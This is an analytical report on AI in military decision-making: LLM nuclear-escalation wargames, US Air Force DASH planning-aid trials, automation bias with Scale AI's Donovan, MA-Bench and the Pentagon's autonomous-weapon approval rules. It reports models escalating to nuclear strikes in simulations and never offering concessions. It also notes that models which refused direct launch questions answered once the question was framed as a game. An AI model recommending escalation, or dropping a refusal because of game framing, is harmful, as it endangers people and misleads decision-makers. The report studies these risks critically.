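The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tried a more controlled design in early 2023. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two tabletop exercises with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players led Green, a fictional nuclear power, in a dispute with its nuclear rival, Purple, over an ally that Purple was threatening. CSIS randomly split them into two groups that differed only in whether their intelligence showed how far Purple had built AI into its national security system.

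Purple followed a script that escalated the crisis regardless of what the players did. In the first round, the players chose three responses from a menu of 24 covering diplomacy, information, military action and economic pressure. In the second, Purple's missiles hit bases in the allied country and killed four Green military advisers. In the third, Purple attacked early-warning radars and airfields in Green itself and threatened to use nuclear weapons. Players had to choose military responses and decide which part of Purple's command network to attack.

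CSIS found no significant difference between the groups' initial responses to the crisis. Both groups combined several kinds of pressure and looked for ways to calm things down. The group that didn't know Purple's capabilities put more effort into diplomacy, partly to find out what they were. CSIS concluded from the later rounds that attacking a rival's algorithms could blind it and trigger an automated nuclear response.

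CSIS's conclusion that AI "does not pose risks on its own" goes further than its experiment supports. The experiment varied what players knew about a rival's AI, and no AI made decisions in it. With about 15 players in each group, it would also have had trouble detecting a difference smaller than about 50 percentage points in a yes-or-no choice. The effective sample was even smaller because players in the same room discussed the crisis together. CSIS's finding of no difference when people planned around a rival's AI is therefore compatible with the accidental escalation in RAND's game, where fast machines took part in the fighting.

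### Games that only models play

Language models cost less to use than expert players, so researchers can repeat a crisis far more often with them. In an early and influential study, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of one model play eight countries. They tested five models this way, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. On each simulated day, every country chose up to three of 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and another model worked out the consequences.

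All five models escalated in ways hard to predict, and in some cases they used nuclear weapons. The worst was GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers people prefer. These models are now even more out of date than those in the Hoover comparison.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) ran a partial replication using the same kind of game with one small model, Mistral-7B, and found that the results depended heavily on settings. Cutting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, from 1.0 to 0.01 lowered the average escalation score by 48%. Asking it to write some thoughts about de-escalation before acting lowered the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks.

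Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their result undermines the idea that a model has one fixed level of aggression. But their game didn't measure whether countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. And if a user can halve escalation by adding fewer than 50 words, a user could presumably also raise it by accident.

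Payne (2026) used much stronger models in *AI Arms and Influence*: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games across seven crisis scenarios. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war.

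At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception was a 40-turn game between two instances of GPT-5.2, in which neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its appearances, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Full strategic war was rare, and only Gemini deliberately chose it, once.

The headline figure of 95% is the share of whole games that included a nuclear strike, so it sounds more extreme than a rate per decision would. An average game had about 16 turns, or about 31 choices by the two sides. If each choice had an independent 9% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 95% of games would include one. The choices of Payne's models weren't independent, and their true rate per choice may have been higher, but the figure doesn't mean that a model would recommend a nuclear strike 95% of the time.

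The game also contained random accidents, which always replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. Accidents occurred in 86% of games and caused both of GPT-5.2's strategic wars. Some of the tactical strikes in the count may have been accidents too.

In roughly 650 choices, the models sometimes reduced the level of violence but never chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. Accidents don't explain this, and a test that measures only nuclear use would miss it. An adviser that never suggests a small concession leaves a leader with fewer ways out of a crisis, even if it also never suggests a strike.

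GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended appearances, but in all eight with a deadline. Against the other models, it lost every open-ended game and won 75% of those with a deadline. Payne concludes that evaluators should test models under different time limits, because a model that looks restrained without a deadline may not stay restrained with one. He cautions that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so other features of those scenarios could have contributed.

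### Model, training text or game design?

League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected to see the same escalation when they ran their own game. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes the game, a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. In the first version, the AI players set their own goals and wrote their moves freely. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, the designers gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

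League and Dawson suggest that the game's objectives cause the escalation. They ran each version only a few times and say their results can't rule out other explanations. If Red kept its new weapons in the third version, the goal might have caused escalation only in combination with them.

Payne looks for the cause mainly in the models. In the same alliance crisis, Claude and Gemini quickly escalated to threats of strategic nuclear war, while two copies of GPT-5.2 went no further than signalling. He suspects that RLHF gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation, which a deadline could overcome. His explanation fits Rivera and colleagues' finding that the model without RLHF escalated most. However, Payne can't see how OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 and treats the idea as a hypothesis.

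In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) blame models' difficulty de-escalating on the text they learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a war after limited nuclear use. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it. Officials usually express their doubts in private, so a model trained on the public record would learn the threats but not the doubts.

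League and Dawson found a similar pattern, consistent with this explanation, in another set of games about the Napoleonic wars. France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the state of the simulated world, so the model seemed to be reproducing the historical record. But this can't fully explain the results of the nuclear games, because a model trained on the same books found ways out of the crisis when nobody gave Red a goal.

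Payne's results also support the game-design explanation. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with deadlines than in games without them, although its training was the same. In one scenario, the instructions told a rising power that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited that line as a reason to press its advantage. Every game also produced a winner. A model that escalates under such instructions may be playing the game as designed.

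These explanations can all be partly right. A goal may prompt a model to use strategies it learned from its training text, and later training may determine how readily it uses them. The explanations are hard to separate because the published games changed several things at once, as the table shows.

| | Players set their own goals | The game supplies goals |
|---|---|---|
| Players write their own moves | League and Dawson, first two versions: no war | League and Dawson, third version: nuclear use |
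| Players choose from a menu | None of these games | Rivera and colleagues: nuclear use in some cases; Payne: nuclear use in 95% of games |

League and Dawson propose testing all four combinations with the same scenario and the same version of a model. If a menu alone makes models escalate, nuclear use should also appear in the empty cell. If goals are responsible, nuclear use should appear in the right-hand column and be rare in the left. If the model escalates about equally in all four, the cause is probably the model or its training.

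They estimate that this would take a few hundred runs. Fifty runs in each cell would allow a comparison of 100 runs with 100 others for each factor, enough to detect the difference between 40% and 60%, which the Hoover game would probably have missed. The third version gave Red only half of a commander's intent, because it stated an aim but not what sacrifices were acceptable to achieve it. The experiment could easily include a fifth group that receives Red's goal along with a limit, such as no nuclear use without a human leader's approval.

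Testing a single model, however, can't separate the effects of its training text from those of its later training. To do that, researchers could compare a model from before RLHF with the finished version in the same game. They could then train another copy on more writing about restraint and ending wars. If the extra text reduced escalation and nothing else had changed, that would be good evidence for Panda and Reddie's explanation.

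Another recent experiment changes only the language of the prompt. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives nine models the same nine-round history of a crisis and asks for the next move. Only one side has nuclear weapons, and the rules always make launching them the best move. Because the game stays the same, any difference between languages must come from the models and what they learned. The advice in the paper's full title is to ask in Japanese. But because launching is always the best move, the experiment can't show how often models would launch when restraint is the better choice.

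The largest test so far also points to differences between models. Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, worked with CSIS to give eight leading models 151 nuclear policy scenarios and collected about 380,000 responses. Scale AI reports in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) that some models recommended an escalatory nuclear option about 23% of the time and others only 8% on the same scenarios. Adding sentences that increased the pressure for a strike changed the rate by at most about 8 percentage points, and the change was significant for only three models.

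The sentences that added pressure had only a weak effect, which is slight evidence against the idea that wording explains most escalation. But adding pressure is a smaller change than giving a player a new goal, and the models answered questions instead of playing against an opponent who could retaliate. Scale AI says the benchmark can't determine why models differ.

### What this says about advisers and commanders

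For anyone who might take a model's advice, the more immediate finding from Scale AI's test is that models answer inconsistently. When the testers asked the same escalation question five times, models gave five identical answers for only 43% of prompts on average, ranging from 25% for the least consistent model to 72% for the most. An adviser who asks once and gets a cautious answer doesn't know whether the model would have recommended a strike if asked again. Repeating the question would reveal the inconsistency and take little effort.

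League and Dawson point out that repetition also has a limit, because every run of a model shares the same biases. A thousand identical answers would show that the model is consistent but not that its advice is good. There is no record of nuclear wars to check that advice against, so they suggest comparing models with human players, historical crises and mathematically optimal play.

Models' advice also depends on the country they are advising. In Scale AI's test, models chose a nuclear option in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The difference could be a bias or a reasonable response to the two countries' different positions. Testing only the American role would miss it, which matters to a staff that uses a model to predict what an enemy will do.

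Presenting a crisis as a game may remove a safeguard. In the Japanese-language study, several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. Choices in such games are therefore better evidence of what a model can be led to recommend than of what it would tell an official who asked directly.

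None of the model-only games shows what a human commander would do. Panda and Reddie call it a category error to use them for that, because wargames are meant to study human judgment, including how people argue, which intelligence they dismiss and how they explain themselves afterwards. League and Dawson want a wider definition of wargames that includes machine decision-makers, but agree that researchers can learn much more about models than about people from games between models. Payne did not run his game with people, so nobody knows whether experts facing the same options, deadlines and accidents would have used nuclear weapons as often as the models, which used them in 95% of games.

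Human players are also imperfect stand-ins for commanders. The Hoover players advised a fictional president, knew that nobody would die and, by the researchers' own account, had an American slant. League and Dawson note that games generally push players towards action. Experts in a game may be more willing to start a war than officials who would have to live with the consequences.

GPT-4 suggested plans for evacuation, humanitarian aid and public communication that the human team in the George Mason game never considered. In the discussion after the game, the players said they would probably have considered these ideas, and often adopted them, if a staff member or an AI assistant had raised them during play. GPT-4 also ignored some of the questions it was asked. In a real crisis, its users would have to notice such omissions in a long, well-organised answer.

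## Do AI planning aids improve military staffs' decisions, and do staffs catch their errors?

Much of the public evidence on AI decision aids for military staffs comes from a series of US Air Force experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each two-week sprint, teams from several companies and the Air Force write planning software in Las Vegas. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, try it in simulated combat. The published speed and accuracy figures come from the officials who ran the experiments.

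### The first two DASH experiments

In the Air Force's DASH 1 sprint in April 2025, software suggested what a crew could do about a ship, aircraft or unit, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. American and Canadian battle managers played one scenario without the software and then a similar one with it. Henley (2025), writing for the Air Force in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that average decision time fell sevenfold. The software produced three times as many valid solutions as people alone, with about the same error rate.

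The crews always used the software second, after practising on a similar scenario. Practice alone is unlikely to make anyone seven times faster, but it could have hidden a small rise in errors caused by the software. Having half the crews start with the software would have controlled for practice.

DASH 2, in July 2025, focused on choosing the best available weapon for a target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software answered in under 10 seconds, about as accurately as humans. Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A single change to one vendor's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%.

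If that estimate is right, one flaw caused at least two thirds of that vendor's invalid recommendations. Errors like this come in clusters, so a battle manager who understands the flaw can catch it every time, but one who doesn't may approve the same mistake repeatedly. According to the estimate, the vendor could have repaired the flaw, but the official account doesn't report a second run with repaired software.

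The 6,000 solutions average about 300 per problem, far more than anyone could read during a battle. If 70% of such a list were valid, 90 of the 300 options would be unusable. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) reports that the tools ranked their answers, so a battle manager might need to look only at the top few. The accuracy of those few matters most, but officials did not report it separately.

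Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on the team that runs DASH, described the same experiment more cautiously. He said that the software generated ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three, but that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that he described the errors as subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes his example of a plan to use a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather, when the sensor might not detect its target.

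General Claude's remarks don't contradict the official accuracy figure. People also produce unworkable plans, so software can match their error rate and still need checking. But the software may make different mistakes from people, and a battle manager who always accounts for cloud may not think to check whether the software's plan does.

The crews caught some errors. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. But he and his colleagues were there to find faults, often with the developers sitting next to them, whereas a tired staff in a war has other work to do and may never meet the developers.

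Some users also got ideas they would otherwise have missed. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said that when he needed to investigate something, he automatically thought of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment. The software could suggest a satellite, but without that training he might not be able to tell whether it was suitable.

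### DASH 3: 97% against 48%

In September 2025, participants in DASH 3 had to produce complete courses of action, including routes, fuel and supporting aircraft. Seven software teams took part, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the official results. The software produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

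This compares the best tool with typical humans, because the Air Force hasn't published scores for the other tools or for the best human crew. Choosing the top scorer after the event tends to overstate how good it is. If seven equally good tools each had an 85% chance of getting any plan right, and judges graded 30 plans from each, the top score would be about 93% on average, with the extra 8 points due to luck. That effect is much too small to explain a gap of 49 percentage points, but it is a reason to expect the winner to do somewhat worse next time.

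The conditions also made the task harder for the human operators. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind DASH, listed several caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately put the operators under time pressure and chose problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also had to work with unclassified approximations of their usual data and remember about 20 pages of briefing documents.

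The software received the same documents, but according to Ohlund, the company with the winning tool had first normalised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages. The published time of under a minute covers generating the plans but apparently none of this preparation. In a war, somebody would have to repeat it whenever the data arrived in a new form.

Still, some of the machine's advantage was real. People forget briefing documents under stress, and wars present staffs with unfamiliar problems. The experiment is decent evidence that well-prepared software can beat a crew on a new kind of problem when the data are clean, but much weaker evidence that it can beat experienced planners working in their own field.

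The Air Force judged which plans were viable, but neither account identifies the judges or says whether they knew which plans came from a machine. Even qualified judges often disagree about military plans. In *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI planning, four trained planners graded the same 190 points in AI-written plans and split two against two on 26 of them. A different panel might have changed both DASH percentages, though probably not enough to close the gap. The number of plans is also unpublished. A rounded figure of 97% requires at least 29 machine plans, and 48% requires at least 21 human ones, but the real totals could be much larger.

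Neither account mentions jammed links, false reports or missing data. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so staff added its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. The results therefore don't show whether the software would still choose an infrared weapon on a cloudy day. Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations, which Henley defines as incorrect or irrelevant outputs, but software can leave out the weather without inventing anything.

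The 97% also measures the machine's recommendations, not the plans people developed from them. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. This suggests that users reviewed and improved at least some plans, but the Air Force has not published a score for the corrected versions or said how many unworkable plans users accepted.

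Human review might not raise the score. A crew that gets 48% of its own plans right might fix some of the machine's bad plans and spoil some of its good ones. If the best tool produced 97 good plans out of 100, a crew that fixed all three bad ones would still lower the score if it spoiled more than three good ones. Testers need to score staff alone, software alone and both together on the same problems.

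Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversees Air Force command-and-control programmes, has suggested starting with restricted uses of AI. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he says that users can check the software's work if they have a good intuition of what the result should look like. DASH 3 instead gave people problems for which they had little intuition. The software's advantage is likely to be greatest on such problems, but people are also least able to catch its errors there. The airman with no experience of electronic warfare could have received a useless jamming plan without realising it.

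### Longer chains of software

Ohlund said that none of the DASH 3 tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. In May 2026 the Air Force joined three steps in an experiment called MASH. One tool proposed what to do about a target, the next chose the weapons, and the last added the supporting forces. Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that tools from different companies exchanged data successfully.

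Errors can build up along such a chain. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only 73% of the time (0.9³). A later tool might catch an earlier mistake or build a detailed, convincing plan around the wrong target. The Air Force hasn't published validity figures for MASH. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that the data analysis was still under way, though early trends showed much faster decisions.

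A later DASH event changed the rules of engagement during play, according to Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. This is useful because it can show whether the software keeps recommending attacks that the new rules forbid. The official account does not report how the software responded.

### "The machine said it was okay"

The clearest published account of a staff trusting a bad AI plan comes from the US Army War College. On 18 July 2025, officers on a staff course played a wargame about US Army Pacific. One team could use Donovan, Scale AI's planning system, which ran GPT-4o on a classified network. Because of problems in earlier games, the instructors discouraged the team from using Donovan at the start, but the team asked it for a solution as soon as the rules permitted.

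Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) report in *AI Command and Staff* that Donovan's first recommendation looked valid but ignored resource limits. The team built its thinking around the recommendation and realised only 30 minutes into play that the plan wouldn't work. Even then, one player replied, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that this delayed the necessary changes and nearly made the team lose the game.

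Wilcox and Metcalf interpret the episode as a combination of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one hears, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. This reading is plausible and fits the player's remark well. But staffs also cling to bad plans written by people, especially senior people. The game had no comparison team that received the same flawed plan from a colonel, so we can't tell whether the team would have noticed the problem sooner if it had come from a human. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential".

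The team eventually caught the error. It's unclear what led them to it, but the shortage of resources would have become harder to ignore as play went on. In a wargame, a staff can discover such an error without real-world harm, whereas in a real campaign the first sign might be a unit running out of fuel.

Wilcox and Metcalf draw a much broader conclusion from another exercise, held on 1 July 2025. Army strategists in training had to propose a US policy after a Chinese cyberattack, again with help from Donovan. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. At the end, the lead facilitator observed that student proposals had been failing to address Taiwan. Taiwan had not appeared in the scenario, the students' papers or Donovan's output.

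Wilcox and Metcalf argue that generative AI cannot reason abductively because of how it is designed. They use "abductive" for inferences about problems that have no precedent, whereas philosophers usually use it for reasoning to the best explanation of the evidence. They argue that AI can only extend patterns in its training data and will therefore fail when war produces something new.

The exercise doesn't support such a broad claim. The students also overlooked Taiwan, which doesn't show that people are incapable of abductive reasoning. Taiwan is also a familiar subject in discussions of a crisis between China and the United States, so a system that could only repeat familiar patterns might well have mentioned it. The exercise showed only that Donovan failed to raise an important subject on one occasion, and it might have raised it if asked what the group had overlooked.

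Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o. Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledge that the technology has moved on, but their argument is about what such systems can ever do, so newer models are a fair test of it. The *MA-Bench* study provides some evidence from 20 models tested on ten fictional crises, each described in ten to twelve documents. The testers asked the models for the analysis a staff writes before it proposes plans, and checked the results against 1,257 requirements written by planning experts.

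The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of these items right. The models averaged 58% on points stated outright in one document and 33% on judgements that had to be inferred because no document contained them. Software that couldn't go beyond its documents should have scored close to zero on the inferred judgements. This makes it hard to defend the claim that AI cannot handle surprises in war. It doesn't prove that AI can handle every surprise, because the models had learned military doctrine in training and the judgements were not entirely new to them.

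Scale AI, which sells Donovan, led this study, though its results are not very favorable to AI planning. GPT-4o wasn't among the 20 models, so the study can't be used to measure progress since the War College games. It also has no human baseline, because the planners graded the models' analyses but didn't write any, so it doesn't show whether 62% is better or worse than a good staff would score. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues note that a planning team would need a week or more to write one analysis.

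### Noticing what is missing

About 60% of the models' missed requirements in *MA-Bench* were outright omissions, and under 2% involved incorrect or unsupported statements. In one case, a table in the documents named seven partner governments, but the model's analysis referred only to "willing regional partners". The phrase is accurate and reads well, but a staff needs to know which governments they are to arrange flights through their airspace.

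The errors in the other tests were similar. The DASH 2 software left out the weather, and Donovan's plan left out the limits on resources. An omission is harder to catch than a false statement because the reader has no suspicious sentence to check. The reader has to know what a complete plan would contain, which again takes expertise. A checklist could help with standard subjects such as weather and fuel, but it would help less with a point that matters only in one crisis.

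The models were weakest at identifying what information the commander still needed before deciding, meeting only 31% of the requirements. A staff that lets software decide which questions to ask is therefore relying on it for one of its weakest tasks. Each analysis also contained three to five errors of commission, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. A staff could catch many of these by checking the analysis against its sources, if it still had time to read them.

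### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Controlled experiments can separate bias towards machines from ordinary deference to advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Participants identified a target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. This design can detect both automation bias and algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it came from a machine. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the public's.

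This is encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues say they can't definitively attribute the result to military training. People who choose West Point may differ from others their age in many ways, and only 45% of the invited cadets completed the survey. Those who did answered questions for about 12 minutes in return for a little course credit, without facing an enemy or working with exhausted colleagues.

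When people see the machine's advice also matters. The cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas the War College team began with the machine's plan. The West Point result may therefore overstate how well staffs would do with software that writes the first draft. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners think about a problem before consulting AI, which is closer to the West Point procedure. Researchers could test this recommendation by giving half the teams a flawed AI plan at the start and the other half the same plan after they had sketched their own.

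Trusting a machine too little can be as deadly as trusting it too much. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Training that only taught staffs to doubt the machine might prevent the War College mistake but make errors like the Vincennes crew's more likely.

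Better information about the machine might help people judge when to trust it. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, tested this with 60 university students and staff, nearly all of whom regularly played video games. Each participant flew a simulated reconnaissance aircraft alongside another flown by software. One group first read a six-page description of the software, including its strengths, weaknesses and decision rules. A second group had a practice round with the software, and a third received only basic instructions.

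The first two groups learned faster to give the software the dangerous job of approaching enemy weapons, which its aircraft was built to survive. But all three groups had similar average scores, with 1,287 points for those who read the description, 1,295 for those who practised and 1,275 for the third group. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 100 points.

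The description made people use the software differently, but not always better. Many who read it left all the dangerous work to the software, which protected their own aircraft but made them miss the bonus for finishing early. Participants who had practised were more willing to let the software fly in its automatic mode, while some who hadn't practised avoided that mode because they didn't understand it. Most participants found the software's exact formulas too complicated to use during play. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining written information with structured practice and free experimentation.

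These findings may not carry over to a staff reading a plan. The aircraft software followed fixed rules, and its users could see the results within seconds. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) sorts 53 papers on human-AI teams into five types and questions whether insights from one type apply to another. A more relevant experiment for staffs would give one group a list of the planning software's known omissions and count how many that group caught.

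Staffs can catch a smaller share of a planning tool's errors when the tool is more reliable, yet still let fewer bad plans through. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found users made more automation bias errors when software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose, using invented catch rates, that 70% of a tool's plans are valid and a wary staff catches 80% of the bad ones. Then 6% of all plans are bad and get through. If 97% are valid and a relaxed staff catches only 20% of the bad ones, 2.4% get through.

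But suppose an enemy then feeds the better tool false reports, and the share of its plans that are valid drops to 70%. If its users still catch only 20% of the bad plans, 24% of all plans will be bad and get through, four times as many as with the wary staff. A test with clean data would not reveal this danger. Testers could look for it by letting a staff get used to good plans for several days and then corrupting the data without warning.

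### What happens to the time saved

In 2026, at African Lion, a US-led exercise in Morocco, Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero's colleagues took three minutes to make a decision that he said "might have taken two or three hours" five years earlier. They used Maven, software from the American company Palantir that is the Pentagon's main AI system for finding and ranking targets. CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) reports that a person approved the target and ordered an artillery unit to strike it. According to sources familiar with Maven, users could question it in plain English through Anthropic's Claude model.

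This is one officer's account of one drill, and the earlier time is his estimate. CBS News doesn't report whether the target was the right one or how much of the three minutes the approver spent checking it. In that time, the approver could perhaps have looked at an image and asked a question or two, but getting a second reconnaissance unit to confirm the target would probably have taken longer.

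Fast software can leave time for checking. In DASH 2, people took 16 minutes to write three plans, and the software took eight seconds to write ten. A crew could spend 90 seconds checking each of the ten and still finish within 16 minutes, or check only the top three and finish in under five. Whether a crew uses the time this way depends on its commander, who may prefer to spend it on more targets.

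MASH suggests that staffs often use the time they save to process more targets rather than to check for errors. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that one task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour the week before, and that with the software the team completed five or six in the same time, or one every 8 to 12 minutes, including any checking. The official account praises the higher output but doesn't mention how long the team spent looking for errors.

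AI may also leave fewer people to check for errors. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many of the 2,000 presumably did routine work that nobody would miss, but some may have caught errors because they knew that a building had changed hands or noticed that two reports came from the same source.

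A crew that spends 16 minutes matching aircraft to targets also learns which weapons need clear skies and which tanker has fuel to spare, while a crew that receives ten finished plans starts checking them without that knowledge. Wilcox and Metcalf advise staffs to stop using the software whenever they notice that they are losing their understanding of the plan, but staffs may be slow to notice this.

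Checking a plan also carries a risk, because the situation keeps changing while people check. At the invented rate used earlier for the brigade's drones, an average of one change per hour, the chance that something important has changed is about 5% after three minutes and 86% after two hours. Deciding in three minutes rather than two hours therefore removes a major source of error when the target is moving. Ten more minutes of checking would raise the chance of a change from 5% to about 20%, which is worthwhile only if the checkers catch enough bad plans to make up for it. A bridge doesn't move, so a staff planning to destroy one has little reason to skip the check, unless the real target is a convoy crossing it.

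Nobody has published how many errors people catch in a given time, which a staff would need to know to decide how long to spend checking a plan. The Air Force could measure this at a future DASH event by mixing 20 plans with known faults into 80 sound ones and giving some crews one minute per plan and others five. It would have to count the sound plans that crews rejected as well as the faulty ones they accepted, because a crew that rejected everything would catch every fault.

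## What must a military AI system pass before it is fielded?

Suppose the brigade now wants two AI systems for real operations. One is a version of the drone swarm that is allowed to search for tanks on its own after a formation scatters. The other is planning software that recommends which formation the swarm should attack. Either could cause the wrong vehicles to be destroyed, but in the United States they go through different approval processes.

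| Step | What officials check | Drone swarm | Planning software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental test | Whether the system meets its specification, and where it breaks | Yes | Yes |
| Operational test | Whether typical users can do their job with it in realistic conditions | Yes | Yes |
| Live-fire test | How it stands up to attack, and what damage it does | Yes | In part, for attacks on its data and networks |
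| Legal review | Whether the weapon and its intended use are lawful | Yes | Not as a weapon |
| Weapon safety review | Whether it could arm or launch by accident | Yes | No |
| Security approval | Whether it is safe to connect to military networks | Yes | Yes |
| Senior review under Directive 3000.09 | Whether senior officials accept its autonomy | Yes, unless an exemption or waiver applies | No |

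Developmental testers, who are mostly engineers, look for faults early. For example, they would fly a drone swarm over a range, time how long it takes to notice a lost link, and report any faults to the manufacturer. Operational testers then give the drones to ordinary soldiers to see whether a tired platoon can use them against an enemy who fights back. Each service has an operational test agency, separate from the office that buys the weapon. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who also reports to Congress, oversees the most important programmes.

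Lawyers review the weapon's intended use, not every future strike. They need to know whether soldiers can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. For the swarm, they rely on the testers' figures for how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank. A safety board checks for hazards such as a warhead arming in its crate. Security staff decide whether the drones, their control station and the planning software may join a military network.

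The planning software skips three of the seven steps because it is not a weapon. A military lawyer may well advise the commander on a strike the software recommends, but the rules for weapons don't require anyone to check in advance whether the software tends to recommend unlawful strikes.

### The review by senior officials

Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that chooses its own targets also needs approval from three senior officials, once before formal development starts and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The head of research and engineering joins them for the first decision, and the head of acquisition for the second.

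By the second decision, they need evidence that operators can exercise judgement over the use of force, that the weapon stays within the limits its commander intended, and that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A Department of Defense summary describes this review as additional to the testing every weapon goes through. Lawfare, a website on national security law, points out that the policy neither bans nor permits any particular kind of weapon.

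Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review, and neither do supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, such as a gun that shoots down incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review, except for its legal part, when a military need is urgent. Congress has since passed a law on notification of these waivers, which is listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

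Because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review, whether a swarm needs that review depends heavily on how the programme office describes it. The swarm is exempt if the office describes it as attacking one formation that an operator chose. It probably needs review if the office acknowledges that the drones will work out for themselves which scattered tanks belonged to that formation. The drones may be identical in both cases, so switching them from one mode to the other would formally require a new review but might require no new engineering.

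Breaking Defense (2023) reports that the 2023 revision of the directive added a flowchart and a working group to guide programme offices through the process. Experts told the outlet that these additions made a vague procedure usable without imposing major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

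Little public evidence shows how well the review works. Horowitz, whom the Pentagon later put in charge of updating the directive, confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process. After the update, the Pentagon would not tell DefenseScoop (2023) about the review of any particular weapon. The full process may have gone unused in the first decade because nobody proposed a weapon that required it, because designers changed their plans to avoid it, or because every candidate fitted an exemption.

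In July 2026, Just Security inferred that the United States was not authorising any fully autonomous offensive weapons, although the Pentagon had never said so directly. Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, may be the first exception.

### When software chooses the target

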